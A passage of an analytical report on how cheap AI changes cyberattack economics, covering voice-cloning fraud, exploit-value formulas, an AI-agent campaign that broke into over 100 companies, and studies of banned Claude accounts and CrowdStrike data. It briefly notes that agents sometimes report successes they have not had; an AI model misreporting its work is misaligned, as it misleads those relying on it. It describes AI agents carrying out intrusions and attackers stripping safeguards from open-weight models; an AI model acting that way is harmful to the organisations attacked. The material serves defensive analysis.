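The figure of 100,000 accounts is the planned capacity of an unfinished product, so it isn't evidence that anyone saw or believed its messages. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that AI gave influence campaigns no "breakthrough capabilities". By November it was highly confident that their operators used language models routinely. Both findings can be true, since a tool can become routine because it saves work, even if it doesn't make propaganda more effective. Hackenburg and colleagues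 also point out that, in mass persuasion, the number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. Their AI typically had each participant's attention for 14 minutes, which few social media posts get.

### Procedures that rely on recognising someone

Many organisations treat recognition as proof of identity. A help desk resets the password of a caller who sounds like an employee and knows the right details. A manager hires the person who appeared in the interviews, and a finance clerk makes an urgent payment because the boss asked for it on a call. These procedures were reasonable when a good imitation took rare skill or a lot of preparation. When a convincing false identity is easy to create, an attacker can look for a procedure that accepts a voice or face as proof, and may not need a software flaw.

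Criminals were attacking such procedures before they had voice cloning. The intruders who broke into the casino company MGM in 2023 reportedly began by calling its help desk and posing as an employee. Heiding and colleagues put the cost of that attack at $100 million. Voice cloning lets attackers use the same method even if they have the wrong accent or the help desk staff know the person they are impersonating.

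Hiring is vulnerable in a similar way. North Korea has for years placed IT workers in Western companies under false identities, to earn money and sometimes to steal data. Help Net Security reports that the workers now use language models to write their CVs and sound authentic in interviews. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains people to recognise phishing, disclosed that it had hired one of them as a software engineer. He had passed four video interviews, and he passed a background check because he was using a real American's stolen identity. His photo was a stock picture altered with AI. KnowBe4 discovered the deception when the computer it had sent him began loading malware.

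MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE used the same trick in reverse by posing as recruiters. Their profile photos carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that identifies AI-generated images.

Companies can still check a request through a second channel. If a voice identical to the chief executive's asks a clerk to make a payment, the clerk can hang up and call the number in the company's own directory. Even a perfect imitation would then fail unless the attacker also controlled the executive's phone. The argument for calling back is strong, but the evidence consists mostly of individual cases. Arup's employee discovered the fraud by contacting head office after making the transfers, so checking before making them would probably have prevented the loss. None of the experiments described here tested a call-back rule, so they don't show how often busy staff would follow one.

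The second channel also has to be out of the attacker's reach. Arup's employee got a second form of contact, but the fraudsters supplied it. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that broke into email accounts and also linked its own software to victims' WhatsApp accounts, as if it were another of their devices. A WhatsApp message would be a poor way to check an email from one of those victims. Fraudsters also give people reasons not to check, such as secrecy or a deadline, so a call-back rule has to apply to the chief executive too.

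Some deceptions will succeed anyway. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the German university experiment, recommends assuming that attackers will eventually take over some accounts, and limiting what they can do with those accounts.

A second channel gives the least protection in hiring, because the employer has had no earlier, genuine contact with the applicant, and calling the number on a false CV only reaches the impostor. The employer has to check with someone the applicant didn't choose, such as a former employer called on its published number, or ask the new worker to collect the company's computer in person and show identification.

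## Why does cheaper expertise change whom attackers choose?

Most criminals attack for money, so the price of skilled work helps determine whom they attack. Tailored phishing emails, for example, are now cheap enough to send to people who were not previously worth a fraudster's time. Similarly, a small shop with an obscure website may have been safe mainly because nobody could profit from studying it. If studying it becomes cheap, the shop loses that protection.

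### Crude attacks on many people, careful attacks on a few

In the early 2010s about two billion people used the internet, and most neglected even basic precautions. In *When does Targeting make sense for an attacker?*, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research asked why everyone wasn't hacked every day, and suggested that the reason might be economic rather than technical.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) distinguishes scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take some effort for each victim. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* gives the example of phishing, where a criminal who already has the equipment can send ten million emails for hardly more than the cost of sending five million.

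A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people, so each victim has to be worth much more than average. Herley pointed out that targeting works only if a few people have most of the value and the attacker can see who they are. A targeted attacker can easily identify a company's finance director, but would probably never find someone with large savings and a modest house.

Someone who attacks a million people at once needs a method that makes money on average, whereas security advice often assumes a single defender facing an attacker who will try everything, so one weakness is enough to lose. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) illustrates the need for profit with a dog's name, which might occasionally get a criminal into a bank account. Finding the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than they are worth. That was a safe assumption in 2011, but software can now search the web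 for personal details and write a profile for a few cents.

Attackers also waste effort on people who respond but never pay. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) compares these people to a detector's false alarms. As real victims become rarer, a fraudster can profitably pursue a sharply smaller share of them. An absurd story about a Nigerian fortune helps because it drives away sceptical people before they take up the fraudster's time.

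Suppose, using invented figures, that each person who replies costs a fraudster $20 in labour, and one in a hundred eventually pays $1,000. The fraudster then spends $2,000 on a hundred replies to earn $1,000. If a chatbot can handle each conversation for $1, the cost falls to $100. The fraudster can then afford to use a more believable story, which will attract more replies from people who never pay, but also some from careful people who would have ignored an absurd one.

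### The value of an attack

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models could let criminals attack many people and still tailor the attack to each of them. They use a simple formula, in which an exploit is a working way to use a software flaw:

value = (profit per exploit × number of people affected) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

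Suppose a program has 10,000 users and an attacker could make $2 from each. If the exploit costs $100,000, the attacker loses $80,000. If AI reduces that cost to $1,000, the same attack makes $19,000. If a model also reads each victim's files and finds something more valuable to steal, raising the net profit per victim to $7, the attack makes $69,000.

| Cost of exploit | Net profit per victim | Result with 10,000 users | Users needed to break even |
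|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $2 | −$80,000 | 50,000 |
| $100,000 | $7 | −$30,000 | about 14,300 |
| $1,000 | $2 | +$19,000 | 500 |
| $1,000 | $7 | +$69,000 | about 143 |

As the last column shows, an attacker with an expensive exploit needs to target a popular program, even if tailoring increases the profit from each user. A cheaper exploit can make a program with a few hundred users worth attacking.

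Carlini and colleagues think this explains why criminals have mostly ignored obscure software. A flaw in a program with 10,000 users is probably easier to find than one in a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier, because the attacker still has to work out how the program works. Honest researchers also get little money or recognition for examining obscure software, so it may contain simple flaws that nobody has looked for.

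The formula also helps explain the popularity of ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. Almost everyone wants their files back, so the criminal doesn't need to know anything about the victim. But some victims have backups, and others might pay more to keep a particular message or medical record private. Finding it used to require a person to read the files.

Mistakes matter less to this kind of attacker than to most users of AI. If 10% of the attacks in the $2 example fail because the model made something up, the gain falls from $19,000 to $17,000. By contrast, a company would stop using accounting software that made up 10% of its figures.

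### What the models of May 2025 could do

Carlini and colleagues tested whether a model could find valuable material in half a million emails from Enron, an American energy company whose employees' messages became public after it collapsed. They compared the model with a conventional Google tool that companies use to find sensitive data in their documents.

The older tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were passwords. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% of the items it flagged were passwords. The older tool cost $1.50 to run on the whole collection, while the cheapest suitable models cost about $60 to $100. Carlini and colleagues calculated that a criminal would do better with the model if each password was worth more than $0.40, assuming that weeding out false alarms cost nothing. They warn that people emailed passwords much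 more freely in 2002, so the comparison between the tools is more useful than the totals.

The model's advantage over the older tool was larger in some languages other than English. When the team translated a set of documents, the older tool found only 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, less than a tenth of what it found in English. The model's results varied by no more than 6% between languages. People who speak languages that criminals' tools handled badly may therefore lose some accidental protection.

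In a harder test, the team gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails and asked it to describe everyone that person wrote to. It used clues from many separate messages to work out that one employee was having an affair with a colleague. A blackmailer would want this sort of secret, and a keyword search would probably miss it. But no other model the team tried could find the affair reliably, and running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

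Carlini and colleagues also gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 add-ons for the Chrome browser, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported flaws in 54, and the researchers confirmed 19 of them, including three severe ones. Running the model cost $270, or $90 for each severe flaw, not counting the time people spent checking its reports. Companies with millions of users pay honest researchers an average of $501 for a flaw of this type, so one that affects a few hundred people would be worth very little. The researchers concluded that such attacks were possible but not yet profitable.

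They expected prices to fall, and cited GPT-4o mini, which identified passwords better than the original GPT-4 at less than a hundredth of the price. The evidence since then is mixed. Most ARTEX operators use inexpensive Chinese models, but the average price of AI accounts on criminal forums more than doubled in 2026. An attacker can probably get the abilities AI models had in 2025 for less than before, while the newest models remain expensive or hard to obtain.

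The change in what models can do is clearer. In the 2025 tests, models couldn't turn the flaws they reported into working attacks and weren't good at finding unknown flaws in popular software. A year later, Google believed that criminals had used AI to do both.

### A hundred break-ins for about $5,000

One attacker in 2026 came close to what Carlini and colleagues had predicted. Reuters' *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies* describes a campaign that began on 25 September against online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The attacker used Cairn, a free framework for running AI agents, and wrote instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. In about three weeks, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at over 100 companies. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge, who discovered the campaign,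 estimated that it used about $5,000 worth of AI processing.

That is roughly $4 for each site tried and $50 for each successful break-in. The successful ones typically took around 23 hours each, which adds up to some 2,300 hours of work, more than one person does in a year. Under the old trade-off, an attacker could have run a list of known flaws against all 1,200 sites or spent a day studying each of a few, but this attacker gave every site individual attention.

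The campaign also shows how being able to persist with little effort changes the risk to large companies. In one case, the agents found no way into a big company's main application, so they searched public records for related systems and found a control panel. They reported that, after hours of trial and error, they used a subtle flaw in the panel to run commands on the server. The campaign's victims included the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins. SharkNinja said the break-in affected a separate site with product support information, and the Cummins site belonged to an outside supplier. A large company can own or rely on many such minor systems, and they may be as neglected as a small shop's website.

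In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) expect attackers to enter through systems like these and then move on to more sensitive ones. Reuters doesn't report that this happened here.

TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that the cost is an estimate, which excludes the attacker's own time. The list of victims comes from the records of the attacker's Cairn installation, and only a handful of companies acknowledged a problem. Agents sometimes report successes they haven't had, so the true total could be lower. But a success rate of about 8% isn't unusual. Realtid's *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* gives a typical rate of around 10% for the AI hacking tools that NorForge has followed.

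### Getting paid

The break-in cost $50 in AI processing, but breaking in does not by itself make money. According to TechRadar, the attacker apparently wanted lasting access to shopping and payment systems to steal money later. Reuters could not establish how much data the attacker took, if any. If only one in ten such break-ins led to a theft, each theft would have to bring in more than $500 to make a profit after the AI processing costs alone.

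Thieves who use AI still need somebody to buy the data or pay the ransom. In August 2026 Raphael Satter of Reuters reported on a group called Aur0ra, which had used the coding assistant Cursor to break into several companies. The group later listed at least one victim, an American title insurance company, on its website for leaked data. Criminals usually name a company on such a site after it has refused to pay, so this one evidently hadn't paid.

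A model can write the messages in a ransom negotiation, but a person usually has to decide what to accept and whether the victim is bluffing. Stolen money also has to pass through exchanges and other people's bank accounts before the thief can spend it safely. Binance says it froze or intercepted almost half of what the thieves took from it.

Suppose the gang in the invented example could tailor its attack to all 10,000 victims but had enough negotiators to collect the larger sum from only 2,000. It would make $7 from each of those and $2 from each of the others, and its gain would be $29,000 instead of $69,000. Cheaper hacking would still help the gang, but after a point it would earn more by recruiting another negotiator than by finding another flaw.

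Competition could reduce the profit further. If many criminals can break into the same sites and steal the same card numbers, buyers will pay less for each one. The operator of exploit_agent had a script for removing rival attackers' software from web servers, which suggests that more than one attacker is already breaking into some sites.

These limits could weaken too. Carlini and colleagues point out that ransomware gangs already have a mature market of ready-made tools and that Bitcoin made illicit payments much easier. A group that is good at breaking in can also sell access to one that is good at extortion, as TeamPCP did through its partnerships.

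In another of their tests, Carlini and colleagues had Claude send $500 through a bank's website from a session the attacker was assumed to control. This took 11 clicks and seven text entries and cost about $3. In practice, the bank asks for a second confirmation before it pays a new recipient, which would have stopped the theft. Companies can therefore make attacks less profitable by protecting payments, even if they can't prevent every break-in.

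### Attackers who don't need a profit

The formula fits a criminal gang better than a spy agency, because a state that wants a particular ministry's secrets doesn't need to recover the cost of the attack by selling them. Carlini and colleagues left states out of their analysis because states already had the resources they needed, and the models of 2025 were unlikely to add much.

Even a well-funded agency has a limited number of skilled people. ARTEX let the spying group Vapor Panda attack more than 200 organisations in one campaign. An agency with that capacity can attack both a foreign ministry and the ministry's suppliers, so it may target less important organisations because including them takes almost no staff time.

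Some states also buy stolen information from companies that have to make a profit. Semafor's *US blames Chinese company for NASA, DOJ hacks* (2026) reports that the FBI traced break-ins across every branch of the US federal government to a private Chinese company, which sold what it stole to China's intelligence services. China denies engaging in hacking. Such a contractor has the same reason as a criminal to care what each break-in costs, even if its customer doesn't.

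### More attacks, better attacks or bigger targets

Carlini and colleagues' formula covers one attack by one attacker. The research organisation SaferAI has tried to estimate how AI affects the total harm from many attackers. Its paper *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) describes nine models, each of a different kind of attack. Every model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

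They compare a world with little or no use of AI to one in which attackers use the best systems available at the time. They divide the difference, called uplift, into three kinds. Volume uplift means more attacks. Efficacy uplift means a larger share of attacks succeed. Target uplift means attackers can take on larger, more valuable and better defended victims.

Small increases in the four quantities can greatly increase total damage because the quantities multiply. In a hypothetical case, 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $200,000 of damage, for a total of $10 million. If AI raises each of the four by 20%, the total more than doubles, to about $20.7 million.

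In seven of SaferAI's nine models, expected harm was higher with AI than without it. None of the four quantities accounted for most of the increase across the models. AI also did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, although people often assume it would.

Target uplift may complicate the prediction that attackers will turn to small victims. Cheaper expertise makes a shop with 300 customers worth attacking, but it may also let a gang that used to attack small companies try a hospital group or a power company. The stronger effect for a particular gang probably depends on what limited it before. A skilled gang that was short of time can add smaller victims, while one that lacked skill can attempt larger ones.

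The estimates are very uncertain. Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts to estimate how AI would affect one of the scenarios, and used language models playing the part of experts to produce estimates on a larger scale. Both groups had to use AI systems' scores on two sets of security exercises to infer what real attackers could do. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The language models often predicted less uplift than the human experts.

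Multiplication also magnifies errors. If each of the four quantities were twice its true value, the total would be 16 times too high. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their method is more useful for finding where experts disagree, for example over whether AI brings in new criminals or only makes existing ones busier.

### The adversarial discount

SaferAI's models estimate what attackers gain from AI, but defenders invest in it too, and each side reacts to the other. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) studies this contest mathematically. The discount is the value a defence loses once attackers adapt to it. If a company becomes good at detecting intruders, for example, attackers work on avoiding detection. If it becomes good at sorting through alerts, they can flood it with false ones. Neither response is new, but AI makes adapting much cheaper.

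In Bono's model, the chance of a breach is:

q = q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)]

Here q₀ is the chance of a breach when neither side uses AI. The defender invests d in AI, δ is how effective that investment is, and s reflects the quality of the defender's information about attacks. The attacker's AI makes attacks stronger, which raises h from its starting value of 1, and it also reduces δ.

An invented example illustrates the two effects of the attacker's AI. Suppose the original chance of a breach is 20%, and the defender invests enough to make δds equal to 3, which reduces the chance to 5.9%. The attacker then adopts AI that doubles the strength of attacks, and the chance rises to 11.1%. If that AI also halves the effectiveness of the defence, a discount of 50%, the chance rises to 16.7%. The investment still halves the chance of a breach, which would be 33.3% without it.

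The second effect depends on how much the defender has spent, because an attacker gains nothing by adapting to a defence that doesn't exist. A larger defence can therefore encourage attackers to invest more in getting round it, though beyond some point it can be strong enough to discourage further investment.

Bono's main result concerns organisations with many places to attack, such as mail accounts, laptops, cloud servers and AI assistants. A defender that treats each place separately spreads its effort more thinly as the number grows, and in the worst case the protection of each approaches zero. But if a warning from one place fully improves detection in all the others, the attacker gains no advantage from having more places to attack.

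The same reasoning applies between organisations. Each of Vapor Panda's victims could see at most its own break-in, while CrowdStrike could see the whole campaign. Bono argues that companies spend too much on private protection, some of which only diverts attackers to other companies, and too little on sharing what they learn. The formal model doesn't cover this part of the argument. Sharing can't stop a supplier's poisoned update from arriving, but it may help victims notice what the attacker does next.

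In the model, either attackers or defenders can have the advantage, depending on how quickly attackers adapt and how well defenders use their information. Nobody has good measurements of those two things, so the model doesn't establish who is winning.

### Who gains more from cheap AI?

Zhuo and colleagues think attackers have an advantage over defenders, because an attacker can fail against 1,100 of 1,200 sites and still profit from the other 100, while each company has to protect everything it owns. They also argue that refusals and filters won't hold attackers back for long, because attackers can use open-weight models and remove the safeguards.

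They propose that defenders build AI agents that attack their own systems, so that they find the weaknesses first. Fagerland gives companies similar advice, Realtid reports. But criminals might obtain these agents, as they did with ARTEX. Zhuo and colleagues propose keeping the strongest agents inside closely monitored test networks and using what they learn to train other agents that can only defend. This would reduce the risk of a leak, but smaller companies would depend on whoever ran the test networks.

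Cheap testing does favour the defender in one respect, because it can continue indefinitely. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves that a system with a fixed number of possible attacks will eventually be safe from all of them, provided that each round of testing has some chance of finding each remaining attack and that repairs work and last. With 1,000 possible attacks and a 1% chance of finding each in any round, about 990 rounds give at least a 95% chance of complete protection. A company might be able to afford that many rounds using software, though never using human testers.

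These conditions are hard to meet, however. An AI assistant that gains new tools or reads longer documents also gains new weaknesses, so some may always remain. Defenders also have to repair the flaws they find. Bono notes that an attacker can use a new method immediately, while a company must first make sure that a repair won't interrupt its service or break other software. Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (*Make the Adversary Spend More*, 2026) similarly expect warnings about flaws to become plentiful while the ability to act on them remains scarce. Even if AI can write a repair, a hospital may have to wait to install it until it can safely restart a machine.

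A defender can deter a profit-seeking attacker without being impenetrable. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, a company can spend money on finding flaws in advance or on repairing the damage quickly after a break-in. Quick repair may not change the chance of a break-in, but it gives the intruder less time to profit, which lowers the profit per exploit in the earlier formula. Deterring an attacker may still cost more than it is worth to the company.

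Cantelli-Forti and colleagues want to raise attackers' costs with decoys that remember each intruder. An intruder who returned would find the files and backdoors from the last visit still in place, and so might keep working on a system that contains nothing of value. The researchers expect this to discourage opportunists more than spies, who may be willing to spend almost anything to get a particular secret. The prototype they tested doesn't have this memory yet. It cost about 63% less per session than a decoy that used a language model for everything, but they haven't measured how much it costs attackers. An attacker whose agent costs $4 per site loses little when a decoy wastes the agent's day, so a company might need many decoys to deter one.

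Whether cheap AI makes a program safer depends largely on whether anyone is responsible for repairing it. The maker of a popular program can use AI to search for flaws and then protect millions of users with one update, so that program could well become safer. When Carlini and colleagues reported flaws in little-used browser add-ons to the developers, only one replied and fixed the problem. The domain name behind another add-on had expired, so anyone could have registered it and sent malicious instructions to the add-on's users. As popular software becomes harder to attack and neglected software becomes cheaper to study, profit-seeking attackers have more reason to target people who depend on neglected software.

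## Do records of real attacks show attackers changing?

If cheap AI has changed whom criminals attack and how, the change should eventually appear in counts of ordinary attacks. Individual campaigns are poor evidence of a trend, because investigators tend to publish the unusual ones. A security company that finds a spying group attacking 200 organisations with AI agents will write about it, but has little reason to describe another thousand break-ins that used stolen passwords. To measure a trend, somebody has to count attacks the same way over a long period. Most of the organisations that have tried to do this sell AI models or protection against attacks.

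### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

One of the most detailed counts comes from Guru and colleagues, whose study of 832 banned Claude accounts covers March 2025 to March 2026. Automated checks and human investigators had identified the users. Anthropic banned more accounts, but the study includes only those with enough detail to identify the user's methods. The team summarised each account's activity, picked out the methods and matched them to entries in ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics ATT&CK then had.

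The team then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts.

| Part of the score | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear harmful intent, technical skill, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | A model that can do what the user asks, through a tool that can act automatically |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential harm |

Risk formulas usually multiply these three things, so a zero in one makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead, so that someone who had written working malware would score high even with no sign of a victim yet. The score therefore helps Anthropic decide which users deserve attention, but doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

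The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute the rise to a shift from building malware towards working inside victims' networks. Searches for user accounts on a network rose by 8.9% and automated theft of data by 6.2%, while development of malware and other tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%.

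These shifts are small compared with the jump in risk. The most common techniques hardly changed, and the median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Lateral movement was the best single sign of a high-risk account, but only 54 accounts ever used Claude for it. If the two halves had similar numbers of accounts, about 94 more accounts were rated medium risk or higher in the second half, so lateral movement alone can't explain the rise. The scoring system also gives extra weight to this kind of work, which accounts for part of its association with high scores.

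Some of the rise could come from the way the study measured risk. If many accounts were just below the line between low and medium risk, a slight increase in each score would push many of them over it. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. With more evidence, an investigator can see a user's intent and the likely harm more clearly, which could raise the user's score even if their behavior hasn't changed.

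The direction of the change is believable, since several campaigns later in 2026 used agents for this kind of work, but the size of the change is much less certain.

### Thirty techniques, with or without a person

The study's ATT&CK entries record an intruder's methods, but not whether a person or an agent chose them. Suppose one intruder asks a chatbot how to carry out 30 techniques and types each command by hand. Another gives an agent a goal, and the agent carries out the same 30 techniques, deciding what to do after each. An investigator would record the same 30 entries for both.

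All 13,873 of Anthropic's observations fitted an existing ATT&CK entry, so the mapping did not show that anything was missing. But the version of ATT&CK that Guru and colleagues used had no entry for orchestration, their term for an AI system choosing the order of the steps and changing its approach along the way, as GTG-1002's agent did.

Security companies use ATT&CK to compare their findings, so attacks could become much more autonomous without any change in the statistics they exchange. Guru and colleagues propose new categories that apply across the stages of an attack and record who or what made the decisions. MITRE's additions in October 2026 fill part of the gap. To measure a trend with these additions, investigators will first have to apply them to older cases, where the victim's logs may not show whether a person or an agent chose the next step.

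### What each observer can see

An AI company sees only its own users, so if Anthropic became better at blocking attackers, some would move to another model and disappear from its records. Banned accounts are also a biased sample of attackers, because they include only those Anthropic caught. Someone who spread an attack across many stolen accounts might appear in the data as several minor offenders or not at all.

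Security companies have the opposite problem. They can examine the victim's computers but rarely the attacker's. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company found an attacker using about a dozen AI agents to write malware and test it against security products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. The agents produced nearly 80 modules. Sophos discovered this only because the attacker was working on a device inside a customer's network. It found no sign of AI inside the finished malware, so a later victim probably could not have known that AI had helped make it.

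Sophos concludes that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can prove. That seems right, but it leaves open how much more common they are.

Security companies also benefit when customers are worried. CrowdStrike (2026) announced a service that attacks customers' systems to find weaknesses, and promoted it with one of its own cases, in which an agent had copied 726 databases. This interest is a reason to ask how a company produced its figures, but not to assume they are false. Some security companies have argued against alarm. Sophos cites GuidePoint, which considered fears of fully autonomous ransomware overstated, and Recorded Future, which found no confirmed malware that carried its own AI model and ran it on the victim's computer.

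Several sources that seem separate also share the same evidence. Verizon, an American telecommunications company, publishes the Data Breach Investigations Report, a widely used annual review of security breaches. For the 2026 edition, Anthropic supplied its analysis of 11 of the 12 months in the study of banned accounts. Where the report and the study agree about how attackers use AI, it may only be because they draw on the same data.

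Official records can have this problem too. The OECD, an international economic organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Surge as Adversaries Exploit and Target AI Systems* treats CrowdStrike's annual report itself as an incident, with an AI-generated explanation of why it qualifies. CERT-EU's briefing for August 2026 repeated a security company's account of North Korean-linked hackers exploiting a new Windows flaw. Such briefings are useful warnings, but anyone who counted them as independent government data would count the same finding twice.

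The FBI's warning about ARTEX deserves more weight, because the FBI investigates crimes and doesn't sell a product. It is good evidence that attackers are using the software against many kinds of organisation. But it covers one tool over a few months, so it can't show whether attacks in general have increased.

### Speed

Breakout time is how long intruders take to move from the first computer they break into to another one. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that criminal groups averaged 29 minutes in 2025, 65% faster than in 2024, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes. The fastest took 27 seconds.

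Agents can keep up a high speed for much longer. In *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026), CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers describes an agent that Vault Panda, a Chinese-linked group, used to run 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, or about one every three seconds.

Attackers also begin quickly once they have working code. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) says that, for flaws with a published demonstration exploit, 88% of the exploitation the company saw in the first half of 2026 took place within 48 hours of the demonstration's publication. The figure leaves out flaws that nobody attacked and attacks that CrowdStrike didn't see, so it doesn't show that attackers exploit 88% of flaws within two days.

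On 10 June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, and cited AI as one reason attackers now exploit flaws sooner after disclosure. Sophos reports that attackers exploited one newly disclosed flaw within 24 hours and another, in LiteLLM, within 36 hours. The directive is evidence of what officials believed, and they may have relied on the same security companies as everyone else.

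Several kinds of measurement give fairly strong evidence that attackers have become faster. It is harder to say how much of the increase in speed is due to AI. Breakout times fell sharply in 2025, before agents commonly ran intrusions. An attacker with a valid password can move quickly without any AI, and CrowdStrike describes stolen credentials as one of the main ways attackers get in. The effect of AI is clearest in the attackers' preparation. Sophos thinks the dozen agents it discovered did in days what would have taken a person weeks.

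### Volume

CrowdStrike announced in February 2026 that "AI-enabled adversaries" had increased their operations by 89% in 2025. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reported that the number of AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled, and CrowdStrike's own headline made a similar claim. These statements differ because a gang that used a chatbot to write one script might count as an AI-enabled adversary even if most of its attacks that year involved no AI. The total could also have risen because CrowdStrike learned that more of the groups it already followed were using AI.

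CrowdStrike's count of all intrusions rose by only about 4% between July 2025 and June 2026, compared with 27% the year before. The company had also widened its definition to include automated attacks as well as those in which a person types the commands. If it didn't recount the previous year under the new definition, the real growth may have been even smaller.

CrowdStrike interprets the slowdown as a sign that attackers are maturing, putting more effort into complex campaigns and less into crude attacks on many victims. Other explanations, such as better prevention, also fit. Whatever the cause, the 4% figure is hard to reconcile with a widespread surge in AI attacks before July 2026, when ARTEX appeared.

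The later figures suggest a sharp increase in attacks by agents, but they come from interviews. Meyers said in September that CrowdStrike had tracked about 26 attackers who used agents in the previous 30 days, more than in the year before that. CrowdStrike follows more than 290 named groups and 150 unnamed clusters of activity. If the 26 were among them, they made up about 6% of the total.

Three months later, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said on American television that almost half of the attacks the company had tracked in the previous month were AI-assisted. Thoelcke (2026), in *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted*, notes that nobody has independently verified this. Kurtz was also talking to investors about strong sales growth. An attack can be AI-assisted without an agent running it, and a few busy groups can account for many attacks,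 so his figure doesn't contradict Meyers', and the two can't be combined to show a trend.

Three publications describe another CrowdStrike statistic in different ways. The *2026 Threat Hunting Report* says that AI agents triggered detection leads, or events that may deserve investigation, at 2.5 times the rate people did. In its press release, CrowdStrike (2026) wrote that the agents' leads "grew at 2.5x the rate", which compares growth instead. Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026) treats the same number as a measure of risky behaviour on companies' computers.

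None of these versions is a count of attacks. A company's coding agent can trigger a lead while doing its job, and CrowdStrike (2026) says the increase makes malicious activity harder to distinguish from expected AI activity. CrowdStrike's systems produce more than 14 million leads a day but only about 36,000 alerts to customers a year, or one alert for roughly every 140,000 leads.

### Twenty-two zero-days in August

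Google's count of zero-days goes back further. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts only flaws that attackers exploited before a fix was publicly available. It tracked 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google*. SecurityBrief Asia's *Google warns of surge in enterprise zero-day attacks* (2026) reports that Google regarded this range as stable.

In August 2026, Google counted 22 zero-days, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025, Help Net Security reports. If zero-days occurred independently at the 2025 rate, a month like this would happen by chance less than once in a thousand years. But they can arrive in clusters, because one attacker may combine several flaws and one investigation may uncover them all. Even so, a jump this large probably reflects a real change in what attackers are doing or in how often somebody notices.

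The count is consistent with both of those explanations. Defenders also have AI tools, which may help them recognise attacks they would once have missed. Google warns that its totals can change as old incidents come to light, and that it can't independently confirm every outside report it uses. A few more months at this level would be much better evidence than August alone.

People are also finding more software flaws, though estimates of the increase differ widely and cover different things and periods. Kurtz gives a fourfold increase in a year. Google found that disclosures and exploits had nearly doubled between January and August 2026, while Expert Insights cites a 62% rise in entries in the main public list of flaws. Many of the discoveries presumably came from honest researchers, so a rise in known flaws doesn't necessarily mean a rise in attacks, but attackers can use each published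 flaw against anyone slow to fix it.

Attributing August's zero-days to AI would also be premature. Google could name an attacker for fewer than half of the zero-days in 2025, and the attackers it named were mostly spyware companies and Chinese groups, which have long had the money and skill to find flaws by hand. Google believes criminals used AI to develop a zero-day attack it discovered earlier in 2026, but one case can't explain the August total.

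### Skill

Guru and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between banned users' technical skill and the rest of their risk scores. Differences in skill therefore account for only about 8% of the differences in the rest of the score. The number of techniques a person used was an equally weak guide to risk, with a correlation of 0.27.

This could mean that AI now lets unskilled people do dangerous things, although a high score doesn't mean that a break-in worked. Claude judged each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, and errors in those judgements would make the correlation look weaker than it is. The most skilled attackers may also be missing from the data because they are better at avoiding bans, and leaving out one end of a range usually hides part of a relationship.

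Records of successful break-ins are more direct evidence, but there are few of them. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026) describes four attackers whose agents CrowdStrike studied between May and August 2026. The least skilled, who had only a limited grasp of basic security, collected 819 ready-made skills from public sources, gave them to Claude Code and broke into government and private organisations.

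Two of the four used simple software to run their agents and still got into "numerous organizations" (quoted in Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*). CrowdStrike concluded that complicated engineering is not the main obstacle to running such a campaign. It has moderate confidence that agents are turning basic break-ins into something that anyone can buy or copy.

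CrowdStrike found all four because they left their files in folders anyone could open, so the sample probably overrepresents careless beginners and exaggerates how many novices are succeeding. It does show that a novice can succeed against some real organisations.

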